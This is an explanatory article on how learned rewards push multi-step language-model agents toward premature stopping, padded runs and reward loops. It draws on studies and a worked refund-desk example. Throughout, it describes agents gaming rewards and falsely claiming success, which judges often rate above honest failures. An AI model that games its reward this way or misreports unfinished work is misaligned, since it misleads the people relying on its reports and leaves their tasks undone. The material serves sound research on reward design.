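# Premature stopping and length bias in learned rewards for multi-step agents

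## How an agent's run is scored when nothing can check the result

Premature stopping and length bias are faults that AI agents develop when they are trained on an imperfect score. An agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps. At each step it calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next action, until it ends the task or reaches a limit. Some tasks come with a program that can test the result. For the many that don't, developers use a second model to estimate how well the agent did. Training then pushes the agent toward whatever raises that estimate. Two easy ways to raise it are to quit before the hard part of the task and to add steps that only look thorough.

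### Runs, stop actions and step limits

A trajectory, or run, is the full record of one attempt: observations, reasoning, actions and the final message. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal version. At each turn the agent samples an action based on the whole history so far, and the environment returns an observation. This repeats until the agent emits a designated finish action (the stop action) or reaches a maximum number of turns (the step limit). In the paper's software-engineering tasks, a verifier then runs tests on the agent's code and assigns a 1 or a 0.

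*CaRT* (2025) studies a simple form of the stopping problem, in which the policy chooses at every step whether to continue or terminate and receives a reward only when it terminates. In the paper's example, a medical interview, continuing adds one more question and answer, and terminating passes the conversation to a separate model that makes a diagnosis.

A run can also end because the step limit cuts it off, which is a truncation. Gymnasium, a widely used software library for training environments, keeps the two endings apart. As Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, explain, termination depends on the state that the agent has reached, while truncation means only that time ran out. The difference changes the arithmetic of training. After a termination no further reward can come, so the algorithm sets the value of the future to zero. After a truncation it plugs in an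 estimate of what the agent could still have earned. A stop action belongs with the terminations, except that here the agent picks the moment. (Some limits are part of the task and others exist only for the convenience of training, a distinction that Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, work out.)

Neither truncation nor an agent's decision to stop shows whether the task was done. *SWE-Master* (2026), which trains coding agents on test results, found that in about 24.3% of truncated runs, the agent had already fixed the problem but kept writing and revising tests and never submitted. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, compared seven rules for accepting an agent's claim to have finished, using run states with planted defects such as a missing answer or an error hidden inside a tool's reply. The rule that relied on the completion signal alone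 accepted 252 of 288 defective states.

### Where a learned reward comes from

Reinforcement learning trains an agent's policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action given what has happened so far. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself. The agent attempts a task and earns rewards, whose sum is the return. An update then makes the actions in high-return attempts more likely and those in low-return attempts less likely, and the cycle repeats. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), reports that language models are commonly trained with zero reward for every intermediate step and a single score at the end. The update depends on the task only through this score. If the score differs from true success, meaning whether the agent completed the task, training still favors the actions that score well.

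A hand-written checker keeps the two close together, but Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* that checkers for phone agents need engineering for each task and extend poorly to new apps. The substitute is a learned reward, which is a score that a model produces. It usually comes from one of three sources.

An agent's run can be scored by comparing it with demonstrations, which are recorded runs by an expert. A classifier, called a discriminator, learns to tell the expert's runs from the agent's, and the agent gets more reward the more expert-like its run appears to the classifier. The exact reward formula matters. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses a version in which a critic sees an expert answer and an agent answer side by side and either labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. The agent gets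 reward when the critic picks wrongly and partial reward for a tie. On a small arithmetic puzzle, this nearly matched training with a real verifier. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) applies the same idea to features of the text that the practitioner chooses.

The weakness is that the classifier can use any difference between expert and agent text. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that training it simply to separate the two teaches it to recognise style. They therefore label agent answers that agree with the expert's as positive examples, and they divide scores by length so that long and short answers can be compared. Their experiments cover single answers with reasoning, not tool-using runs, though an agent's run gives a classifier even more surface features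 to use.

**Labelled runs.** Developers can also mark runs as successes or failures (or mark the better of two) and train a model to predict the mark. *SWE-RM* (2025) does this for coding agents: the model takes a whole run as input and outputs YES for resolved or NO for unresolved, without executing any tests. Some models score each step instead, which is called a process reward. A reward model can become less accurate as the agent's behaviour changes, so the web-agent system WebRL trains its reward model on the agent's current runs, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026).

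**A prompted judge** needs no training. The developer gives an existing language model the task, some or all of the run, and instructions for scoring it. In the phone-agent study, the best judge agreed with human labels on 90.9% of 931 runs, and using more accurate judges as rewards produced better agents. However, accuracy on a mixed set of runs can overstate how reliable a judge is. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had both trained reward models and prompted judges rank pairs of tool-using runs, and performance dropped sharply on long runs.

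### Why run length is special

A learned reward can depend on many irrelevant features, such as tone, formatting or the use of a particular tool. Length deserves separate treatment because the agent controls it directly. In classical reinforcement learning the environment usually ends the episode, but Yang, Jiang and colleagues observe that in language-model training the model's own policy determines the episode's length, so length both results from training and influences it.

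Length is also easy for the agent to change. Ending a run takes one action and another lookup takes one tool call, whereas getting better at a difficult task requires the agent to find successes by chance and learn from them. Under the usual settings, extra steps carry no penalty, because most language-model training does not discount later rewards. A final score of 0.7 counts as 0.7 whether the run took twelve steps or thirty-two.

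Run length correlates with success for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the work. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, compared 9,374 coding runs and found that every agent's failures ran longer than its successes, because hard tasks take longer. But among runs on the same task, the successful ones were longer, at 44.0 steps against 39.6. A reward model could therefore learn to favor short runs if it is trained on runs pooled across tasks, or long runs if it is trained on same-task pairs.

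### One refund, three runs

Suppose an agent on a support desk must refund a customer whose payment was split across two systems. The first twelve steps are easy, such as verifying the customer, finding the order, and reading the returns policy. The next ten are hard, because the agent has to reconcile the two systems' records before it can refund any money. It succeeds 40% of the time. No program can check the reconciliation, so a learned reward scores the run.

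Run A stops after step 12 with a confident summary saying that the refund is on its way. Run B attempts the hard stage, fails, and reports the failure plainly. Run C skips the hard stage, makes twenty redundant checks of the order and the policy, and ends with a summary as confident as A's. The scores below are invented but plausible.

| Run | Steps | Refund correct? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
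| A: stops early | 12 | Never | 0.6 |
| B: attempt succeeds | 22 | Yes (40% of attempts) | 0.9 |
| B: attempt fails, agent admits it | 22 | No (60% of attempts) | 0.2 |
| C: redundant checks | 32 | Never | 0.7 |

An agent that attempts the hard stage has an expected reward of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. Stopping early earns 0.6 and padding earns 0.7, so training favours both over attempting the hard stage, the only behaviour that ever refunds the customer. The reward correctly ranks a successful B highest, and its only fault is that it ranks a failed attempt below stopping early and padding, which also fail. If every failed run scored 0.2, attempting the hard stage would have the highest expected reward at any success rate above zero.

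Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives direct evidence that judges rank failures in this way. The study examined 1,730 failed runs from simulated airline, retail and telecom support desks. In 616 of them the agent claimed a success that had not happened, such as a refund that the database had no record of. Advani calls this false success. In another 753, called honest failures, the agent admitted that it could not finish. Five judge models, each under five different prompts, then rated a sample for completion. Both kinds of run had failed, so the judges had no reason to prefer either. Yet under every combination of model and prompt, they rated the false success as more complete than the honest failure in roughly 70 to 82% of pairs.

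A judge's accuracy also depends on how much of the run it sees. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk, took correct runs and planted one fault in each. Some faults, such as skipping the eligibility check, left the final reply unchanged. On these, a judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged the faulty run exactly as often as the correct one. When the same model was given the full run and told to check each step, it caught every such fault and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. It also caught 96% of premature stops, but those runs ended in a holding message, which reveals that the work is unfinished in a way that A's confident summary does not. The step-by-step judge did poorly on invented claims. Of four false promises planted in replies, it flagged one every time and the other three only once in 42 cases. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity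 in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) documents that confident reports of unfinished work are fairly common outside such tests.

There is less evidence for run C. Advani also tested judges on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, where the judges saw only the sequence of calls to the apps and no closing message. The best judge scored 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing, and Advani concludes that the judges took longer and more complex sequences as a sign of completion. That judge scored 0.39 without an explicit reminder that read-only calls cannot complete a task that requires a change, and the same reminder made two other judges worse.

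A discriminator can produce the same ranking for a different reason. If the demonstrations contain only refunds that went through, then the failed run B contains mismatched records, retries and an apology, which appear in no expert run. Run A's twelve steps look just like the expert's. The classifier may still detect that run A is missing ten steps, but only if it learns to treat missing steps as evidence that a run is not an expert's.

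In run A, the agent stops prematurely: it chooses to end the run while further work would have had a worthwhile chance of success. Run C shows padding, or steps that raise the learned reward without raising the chance of true success. The agent also stops prematurely in C, though after more steps, because it never tries the hard stage. A bonus for longer runs moves the agent from A toward C, and a penalty on longer runs moves it back toward A. Correcting for length alone doesn't address the low score for an honest failure, which drives the agent away from B.

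One reward can therefore produce both faults, even in the same agent on different tasks. In Advani's AppWorld data, runs that ended in a false claim of success averaged 23 calls on the easiest tasks, against 37 for honest failures. On the hardest tasks, the runs with false claims were longer, averaging 51 calls against 34. Nobody had trained those agents against the judges in the study, so the figures show that false claims occur in both short and long runs, but not what a judge's reward would do. Average length can hide both faults. An agent that produces A half the time and C the other half never issues a refund, yet it averages 22 steps, the same as an honest attempt.

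## Adding up the reward: step signs, end states and totals

A reward can favour short or long runs even before it is trained on data. When a model scores each step, the training algorithm adds up the scores and, by default, counts everything after the end of the run as zero. An agent that stops therefore gets zero in place of the scores it would still have received. Whatever the task, stopping lowers the agent's total compared with continuing if step scores are always positive, and raises it if they are always negative.

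### Three ways to turn a classifier into a reward

The problem is easiest to see when the reward comes from a discriminator, which estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert. Developers usually convert D into a step reward with one of three formulas. Two are common in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a 2016 method that trains an agent to fool a discriminator. The third, from a successor method called AIRL, is the sum of the other two.

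| Step reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Always positive |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | Always negative |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | Either |

All three formulas rank steps in the same order. They differ in where zero falls, and zero is what the agent gets for stopping.

An untrained discriminator outputs 0.5 at every step of the three refund runs from the support desk. Under −log(1 − D), run A earns 8.3 for its 12 steps, an honest 22-step attempt earns 15.2, and the padded run C earns 22.2. Under log D, these totals become negative, so run A, which quits early, scores highest. The third formula gives every run zero.

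That balance doesn't last once training starts. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that a discriminator can easily tell an untrained agent from an expert, so the agent's steps get a low D and the third formula is negative early on. Agents then often learn to finish early instead of imitating the expert. If D is 0.2 on every step, each step's reward is −1.39, so run A totals −16.6 and the honest attempt totals −30.5. The bias should fade as the agent's steps become more like the expert's, but an agent that has already learned to quit rarely reaches the later steps it needs to practise.

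A reward's sign alone can produce what looks like learning. Kostrikov and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated hopping robot whose episode ends when it gets into a bad pose, with the reward −log(1 − D) and the discriminator's output D fixed at 0.5. Every step earned the same positive reward, which contained no information about the expert. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's performance and beat an agent trained to copy the demonstrations directly.

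### A loop that pays more than the expert's path

Training the discriminator does not remove the bias. Kostrikov and colleagues show this with a task that has two states, s₁ and s₂, and a goal where the run ends. The expert goes from s₁ to s₂ and then to the goal. Another agent goes from s₁ to s₂, back to s₁, to s₂ again and then to the goal.

Suppose the reward is −log(1 − D). Write r(s₁) for the reward on the step from s₁ to s₂, and r(s₂) for the reward on the step from s₂ to the goal. The backward step never appears in the demonstrations, so it earns roughly zero. Let γ be the discount factor, by which the algorithm multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The returns are:

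- Expert: r(s₁) + γ·r(s₂)
- Loop: r(s₁) + γ·0 + γ²·r(s₁) + γ³·r(s₂)

Subtracting one from the other shows that the expert's path wins only if

r(s₁) < ((1 − γ²)/γ) · r(s₂).

At the common setting γ = 0.99, the fraction is about 0.02, so r(s₁) would have to be less than about a fiftieth of r(s₂). In fact it is well over half. The step from s₁ to s₂ makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the looping agent's, so the best possible discriminator outputs 1/2 there. The step into the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the looping agent's, which gives D = 2/3. The two rewards are therefore −log(1/2) ≈ 0.69 and −log(1/3) ≈ 1.10. (The paper prints 0.3 and 0.477, which are the same quantities in base-10 logarithms, and the ratio between them is unaffected.)

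With these values, the loop's total reward is higher than the expert's at every γ above about 0.73. At γ = 0.99, the totals are 2.44 for the loop and 1.78 for the expert. Without discounting, the usual setting for language models, the condition becomes r(s₁) < 0, which an always-positive reward cannot satisfy.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, extend the argument to paths of any length. They assume an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed reward for each expert action and none for any other. An agent can follow the expert until just before the last step, then alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one. It gets at least as much reward this way as by finishing when γ is at least 0.618. They call the incentive to stay "survival bias" and the opposite incentive, under log D, "termination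 bias".

### Scoring what comes after the end

Kostrikov and colleagues learn a reward for the end of a run instead of assuming it is zero. They add an artificial state, marked by a flag, that follows the end of every run and leads only back to itself. This state appears in both the expert's data and the agent's, so the discriminator scores it like any other. If the expert finishes and the agent loops, the discriminator classifies the end state as expert-like, and the agent gains reward by reaching it.

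The test used a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block. With −log(1 − D) and no score for the end state, the arm failed completely despite 600 demonstrations. With the repair, it learned quickly, although the demonstrations came from people and were imperfect.

The end state repeats forever, so its score counts γ/(1 − γ) times in the return, or 99 times when γ = 0.99. Without discounting, the sum has no finite value, so a developer training a language model would have to extend every run to the same fixed number of steps.

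The weight becomes a problem when a run can end in several ways. Jena and colleagues compared reward formulas in five small grid worlds. In two of them, Empty and DoorKey, a run ends only at the goal. In the other three, it can also end in failure if the agent opens the wrong door, opens two doors in the wrong order, or touches lava. The table gives the share of test runs that succeeded, with 60 runs per entry.

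| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| log D, with D frozen at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned end-state reward | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Under −log(1 − D), runs always lasted until the time limit. Under log D with an untrained discriminator, the agent in GoToDoor went to the nearest of four doors to end the run. The nearest door is the right one about a quarter of the time, which matches the success rate of 0.25 given in the paper's text, although its table gives 0.38.

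The learned end-state reward did worse than plain log D in all three worlds with bad endings. Jena and colleagues attribute this to the single end state. Opening the right door and opening the wrong one both lead to it, so both receive the same large reward. They used a different training algorithm from the original method, which may explain some of the gap.

The third formula did best, which seems to conflict with Kostrikov and colleagues' warning that its rewards start out negative. Jena and colleagues prove that neither looping nor quitting can beat the expert under this formula, but their proof assumes that the discriminator already gives every expert action a positive reward. An agent that cannot yet produce expert-like steps receives only penalties. The experts' runs in these grid worlds were only about ten steps long, so the agents had a fair chance of finding the right actions by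 accident. Jena and colleagues also disabled an action named Done, so an agent had to reach a door, lava or the goal before a run could end. A language-model agent can usually stop at any step, which makes quitting far easier to discover.

Even when the end state is scored perfectly, the ending itself leaks information, according to the documentation of imitation, an open-source library of imitation-learning algorithms. People design the rule that ends an episode, and that rule usually marks success or failure. In MountainCar and CartPole, two standard test tasks, an algorithm can succeed by learning a single bit, namely whether steps are good or bad. The documentation says that Kostrikov and colleagues' correction only lets all algorithms exploit the leak equally. By default, the library blocks training with GAIL, AIRL or a preference-based method on tasks where episodes vary in length.

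When a language-model agent decides when to stop, the end of an episode is weaker evidence about success than a fallen pole is in CartPole. But if every demonstration finishes with a stop action and many of the agent's runs hit the step limit, the discriminator can still treat stopping as a sign of the expert, regardless of the work that came before.

Developers can quickly test for a sign bias with two tiny environments from *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020). In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the right policy is to keep going in EarlyTerm+ and end the episode at once in EarlyTerm−. Of three implementations of GAIL, two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm−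 and failed on EarlyTerm+. Testing in only one of the environments would have missed the bias in at least one implementation.

### A constant that comparisons leave open

Preference data can also leave the sign of a learned step reward undetermined. In the standard model, the probability that a labeller prefers one stretch of behaviour to another depends on the difference between their summed step rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) considers adding a constant c to the reward for every step, which changes the sum for a stretch of n steps by c × n. If both stretches have n steps, this change cancels and the predicted preference stays the same. The data therefore cannot determine c, and its value in the trained model is arbitrary.

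Adding a constant to every step's reward can reverse the task. Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid world where the agent gets −1 per step until it reaches the goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward gives the agent +1 per step, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Both reward functions fit equal-length comparisons equally well.

Suppose the support desk's reward model gives each of the ten hard steps 0.1. Continuing is then worth 1.0 more than stopping after step 12. If every score were 0.2 lower, continuing would be worth 1.0 less than stopping. A developer could not tell which version the model had learned from any comparison between two ten-step excerpts.

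One remedy is to let some of the compared segments run past the end of the task and assign zero reward to every step after it, which gives the learned rewards a fixed zero point. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, found that this helped but often left an arbitrary bias toward seeking or avoiding the end of the task.

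The same paper predicts which bias a reward will have from the loop with the highest total reward, where a loop is a sequence of steps that returns to its starting state. An undiscounted agent does best by circling forever if that total is positive, and by ending the run if it is negative. In 90 small grid worlds, the paper compared maximising the sum of a learned score over time with taking the highest-scoring action in each state. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 training runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total, together with whether the true task called for ending, correctly predicted which method would do better. Adding the constant c to every action's score does not affect an agent that only compares actions within the same state, because the order of the actions stays the same.

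Comparisons between runs of different lengths do determine the constant c, because c times the difference in length no longer cancels. But any link between length and preference in the labels can then set its value, even one unrelated to the quality of the work.

### Sums, products, means and minimums

A developer with a score for each step also has to choose how to combine the scores. If a model gives every step 0.9, the sum is 3.6 for a four-step run and 9.0 for a ten-step run. Multiplying the scores, as one would to get the probability that every step is correct, gives 0.66 for the four-step run and 0.35 for the ten-step run. The mean and the minimum are 0.9 for both.

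The mean and the minimum look neutral only because the scores are identical. A model is likely to give hard steps lower scores, even when the agent handles them sensibly. For example, the easy and redundant steps of the refund task might score 0.9 and the ten hard steps 0.6.

| Run | Sum | Product | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12 easy steps, then stops | 10.8 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
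| B: 12 easy steps and 10 hard ones | 16.8 | 0.002 | 0.76 | 0.6 |
| C: 12 easy steps and 20 redundant ones | 28.8 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

None of the four methods ranks run B first, although it is the only run that can produce a refund. The sum favours padding, while the product favours quitting. The mean and the minimum both rank A and C above B because they penalise the agent for attempting something difficult. Padding can also mask a bad step when scores are averaged. Three steps at 0.9 and one at 0.3 average 0.75, and adding six more steps at 0.9 raises the average to 0.84.

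Noisy scores give the minimum a further bias, because extra steps can lower it but never raise it. If the model wrongly gives a low score to one good step in twenty, a flawless 12-step run has a 54% chance of avoiding any low score, compared with 32% for a 22-step run and 19% for a 32-step run.

In experiments on mathematical reasoning, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained language models on process rewards and found that summing the rewards made training collapse almost at once. The reward model gave high scores to thinking steps and low scores to wrong solution steps, so the language model learned to write only thinking steps and never attempt a solution.

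Their alternative values a step by the lowest score from that point onward, and gives no credit to steps after the worst one. A run's total then stays within the range of a single step's score, however many steps it has. Models trained this way did about as well as models trained on checked answers, using 30% as many training steps. Even with this method, the researchers saw reward hacking in which answers shrank to one step or none, and they had to adjust the baseline that the algorithm compares each answer with.

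*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports a similar failure in which models repeated unnecessary reasoning steps to collect more reward. It proposes two limits, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes as ways to prevent repetition and excessive length. The first, Clip, caps each step's score. This limits the total over any number of steps only if the capped scores are zero or below, so that each further step lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. The second, Delta, replaces each score with the difference between neighbouring steps' scores. Most of the terms in the sum then cancel, so the total no longer grows with repetition.

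### Progress scores and the payout for stopping

In reinforcement learning, a developer can guide an agent through a long task by giving each state a score Φ, called a potential, and rewarding increases in it. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that these shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged. They also proved that no other kind of extra reward for transitions guarantees this in general. For a language-model agent, Φ could be a judge's estimate after each step of how much of the task is complete.

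The guarantee has a gap at the end of the run. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping rewards over a run of N steps. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel and leave

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Every run from the same start has the same Φ(s₀), so that term cannot affect the agent's choices. The term γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on where the agent stops. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this term remains because each transition subtracts the potential that the previous one added, and no transition follows the last one.

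In Grześ's example, an agent can enter either of two goals. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent picks the goal with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. An earlier suggestion was to cancel the shaping reward on the final step, but Grześ shows that this fails because the same imbalance can occur in the states just before the goals. Setting the potential to zero at whatever state the run stops in solves the problem. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general condition that the leftover term must not depend on the agent's actions.

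In the refund example with no discounting, suppose a judge's progress score starts at 0 and ends at the learned rewards that runs A and B received earlier. The shaping rewards then add up to the same totals as before, 0.6 for stopping after step 12 and an average of 0.48 for going on. The agent's total equals the judge's score when it stops, so to maximize reward it should stop while its work looks good.

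If the final potential is set to zero, the stop action cancels the shaping reward the agent has accumulated. Every run then has a shaping total of zero, so the agent no longer gains by stopping when the potential is high. However, this works only if a separate reward depends on whether the agent succeeded. If the judge's progress score is the only reward, setting the final potential to zero removes all incentive to do the task. The developer then has to leave the final potential in place, and the step rewards add up to a single score for the final state.

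### What a single score removes

Scoring the whole run once avoids several of these biases. The agent can't raise its total by adding positive steps or by stopping early to avoid negative ones. Adding a constant to the score raises every run's score equally, so the ranking stays the same. The developer has no step scores to combine, and the agent gets no reward for intermediate progress.

The zero point can still matter if some runs receive no score. Suppose a judge rates finished runs from −1 to 1, and the training code gives 0 to any run that hits the step limit. An agent whose expected rating is −0.5 then does better by never finishing. Discounting also makes the reward depend on length again, because it shrinks a late score more than an early one. And using a single score doesn't correct a judge that rates a confident early stop above an honest failure.

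### Step rewards for language-model agents

A single score for a whole run gives the agent little guidance about which steps helped, so developers still have reason to score individual steps. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) presents two methods and tests them on ALFWorld, with at most 30 actions per run. ALFWorld is a set of text-based household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet.

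AgentPRM, the first method, requires a real success signal. It runs the agent many times and trains a model to predict, for each action, the total reward that will follow. Because this prediction, written Q(s, a), already covers all future reward, the policy picks actions with high Q and does not add the values up. Adding them would count the same expected success at every step and favor long runs. Since the predictions are trained on real outcomes, the value of the stop action depends on whether the task had succeeded. Over three rounds of training, a small model's success rate rose from 64.9% to 88.1%. The policy could still exploit errors in the predictions. In one experiment that used less data to train the reward model, success fell from 82% to 70% while the predicted reward kept rising.

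InversePRM, the second method, has no success signal and learns from demonstrations. It also trains a Q, but through a classifier that separates expert steps from the agent's. The classifier's input is

Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is an action that the current policy would take there. This difference is the reward implied for a single step. The classifier converts it into a probability D with the logistic function, and inverting that function gives an implied step reward of exactly log D − log(1 − D). InversePRM therefore uses the third discriminator formula, including its negative start.

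The last step of a run has no next state, so Q(s′, a′) has no obvious value there, and Choudhury gives no rule for this case. Filling in a zero makes the same hidden assumption that Kostrikov and colleagues set out to remove. Suppose the classifier gives D = 0.2 to all of the agent's steps early in training. An action followed by nine more steps then has an undiscounted Q of about −13.9, while stopping immediately has a Q of −1.4, so training favours stopping. If the code instead leaves out final steps, the classifier never scores the stop action directly. Its Q changes only when it appears as the next action a′, where the expert's data lower it and the agent's data raise it.

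The published results show neither fault. InversePRM raised success from 64.9% to 86.6% in two rounds, close to the expert's 91.0%, and the average run fell from 14.9 actions to 12.5, against 11.9 for the expert. But ALFWorld ends a game when the agent reaches the goal, so the agent never has to decide that it has finished. A developer who uses InversePRM for an agent with a stop action has to explicitly choose the value after the episode ends, and can check that choice on EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− before running the agent on real tasks.

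## Checking the training data for length cues

Training data can bias a learned reward toward short or long runs even when the totals favour neither. If most of the successful runs in the data are short, a model can reduce its training error by predicting success from length, without assessing the work. The agent can then raise its score just by stopping sooner. In at least one case, an agent exploited a discriminator's length cue during training.

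### Demonstrations leave out the detours

An expert usually knows what to do, so its runs contain few checks and end as soon as the task is done. Developers often shorten the examples further. *SlimSearcher* (2026), a method for training web-search agents, attempts each query four times and keeps only the correct run that uses the fewest tool calls and tokens. *HyperEyes* (2026) attempts each query under a series of increasing turn limits and keeps the shortest success. The tight limits leave no room to refine a search, so the runs it keeps show hardly any refinement. For tasks that turn out to be impossible, *EvoCUA* (2026) deletes every action before the final declaration of failure but keeps the reasoning.

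These methods produce runs for an agent to copy, and efficient examples are useful for that. The same runs would be poor expert examples for a discriminator. They include no expert who tries a second search or investigates a task before declaring it impossible, so the discriminator could treat both behaviors as signs of a non-expert.

Ordinary successes are much messier. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs of command-line tasks by agents built on seven models. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) reports that 663 of 1,294 successful runs on graphical interfaces strayed from the expected path or repeated actions without progress. An agent weaker than the expert has to recover more often, so a reward that penalises recoveries discourages behaviour it needs to succeed.

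### Failed runs keep going

Labelled runs also include failures, which tend to be long because agents rarely notice that they have failed. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, but the median run lasted 27 steps. Once a run was past recovery, only 18% of the agents gave up quickly. Another 24% continued for a median of 21 more steps, most of them spent repairing the wrong problem. Stopping these runs sooner would have saved computing time, but they would still have failed.

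A step limit makes run length a stronger cue for failure. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) sampled 40 runs from each of three coding agents. One of them, RepairAgent, has a limit of 40 iterations. Its failed runs averaged 40 iterations and its successful runs 22, so nearly every failure must have reached the limit. A reward model could label these runs correctly by counting iterations. The successes are also short partly because the limit excludes any that would have taken more than 40 iterations.

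How run length relates to failure depends on the agent. In the same study, AutoCodeRover, which applies a patch without testing it, took about as many iterations when it failed as when it succeeded. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tested agents on questions that require a geochemistry simulator, with a limit of 24 steps. More than 60% of the strongest agents' failures reached the limit, while mid-tier agents mostly failed by committing to an answer too early, typically after 7 to 9 steps. A reward trained on the strongest agents' failures could learn to score long runs low and then overrate a mid-tier agent's early, wrong answers.

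### What studies of coding agents found

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs of three agents on two versions of SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. Failed runs were longer on average for every agent on both versions. The gap ranged from 12.6% for SWE-agent (178 steps against 158) to 82.5% for OpenHands (99 against 54). But some failures were very short. On one version, the third agent's shortest failure took 11 steps, while its shortest success took 28.

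These averages combine easy and hard bugs, so they cannot separate the effect of failing from the effect of difficulty. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that, across all tasks, each of their 19 agents had failures that were 14.0% to 111.9% longer than its successes. Every agent also took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved, so short successes came disproportionately from easy tasks. The pattern reversed when they compared runs on the same task. Successful runs were longer on 263 (63%) of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not.

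Comparing runs on the same task controls for difficulty but not for the agent. Each agent attempted each task once, so every comparison between a success and a failure involves two different agents. In this study, agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks, and they waited longer on both simple and complex bugs. If more capable agents also take more steps, successes will be longer on most tasks even if the extra steps never help. The reversal is therefore good evidence that difficulty drives the pooled pattern, but weak evidence that an agent would succeed more often by continuing for longer.

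Researchers need repeated runs to hold both the agent and the task fixed. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) used a collection of ten runs by one model on each of 500 SWE-bench tasks. They measured how well the length of a run so far predicts failure using AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen failure and a randomly chosen success in the right order, so 0.5 is guessing. Among runs of the same task, length scored 0.502 to 0.503 at every point they checked, up to the tenth turn. Across all tasks, the same predictor beat a classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

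That result covers only the early part of a run, but a reward is usually computed on the whole run. On complete runs, a predictor that used the number of turns, message lengths, errors and repetition reached 0.656. Some of that may come from final length, but the study does not measure how much.

Length was also a poor guide in *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), where five models had to get software from published papers running on a new machine.

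| Model | Average steps | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 44.5 | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.7 | 47.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 57.8 | 27.5% |
| Grok-4.20 | 15.2 | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 21.7 | 7.8% |

The two models with the shortest runs did worst, but among the other three, longer runs did not mean better results. Within each model, failed runs used more tokens than successful ones. But GPT-5.4-Mini's failed runs took less time than its successful ones, 5.8 minutes against 10.2, because the agent ended most of the failed runs itself. The direction of a length cue can therefore depend on whether a developer measures length in tokens or in minutes.

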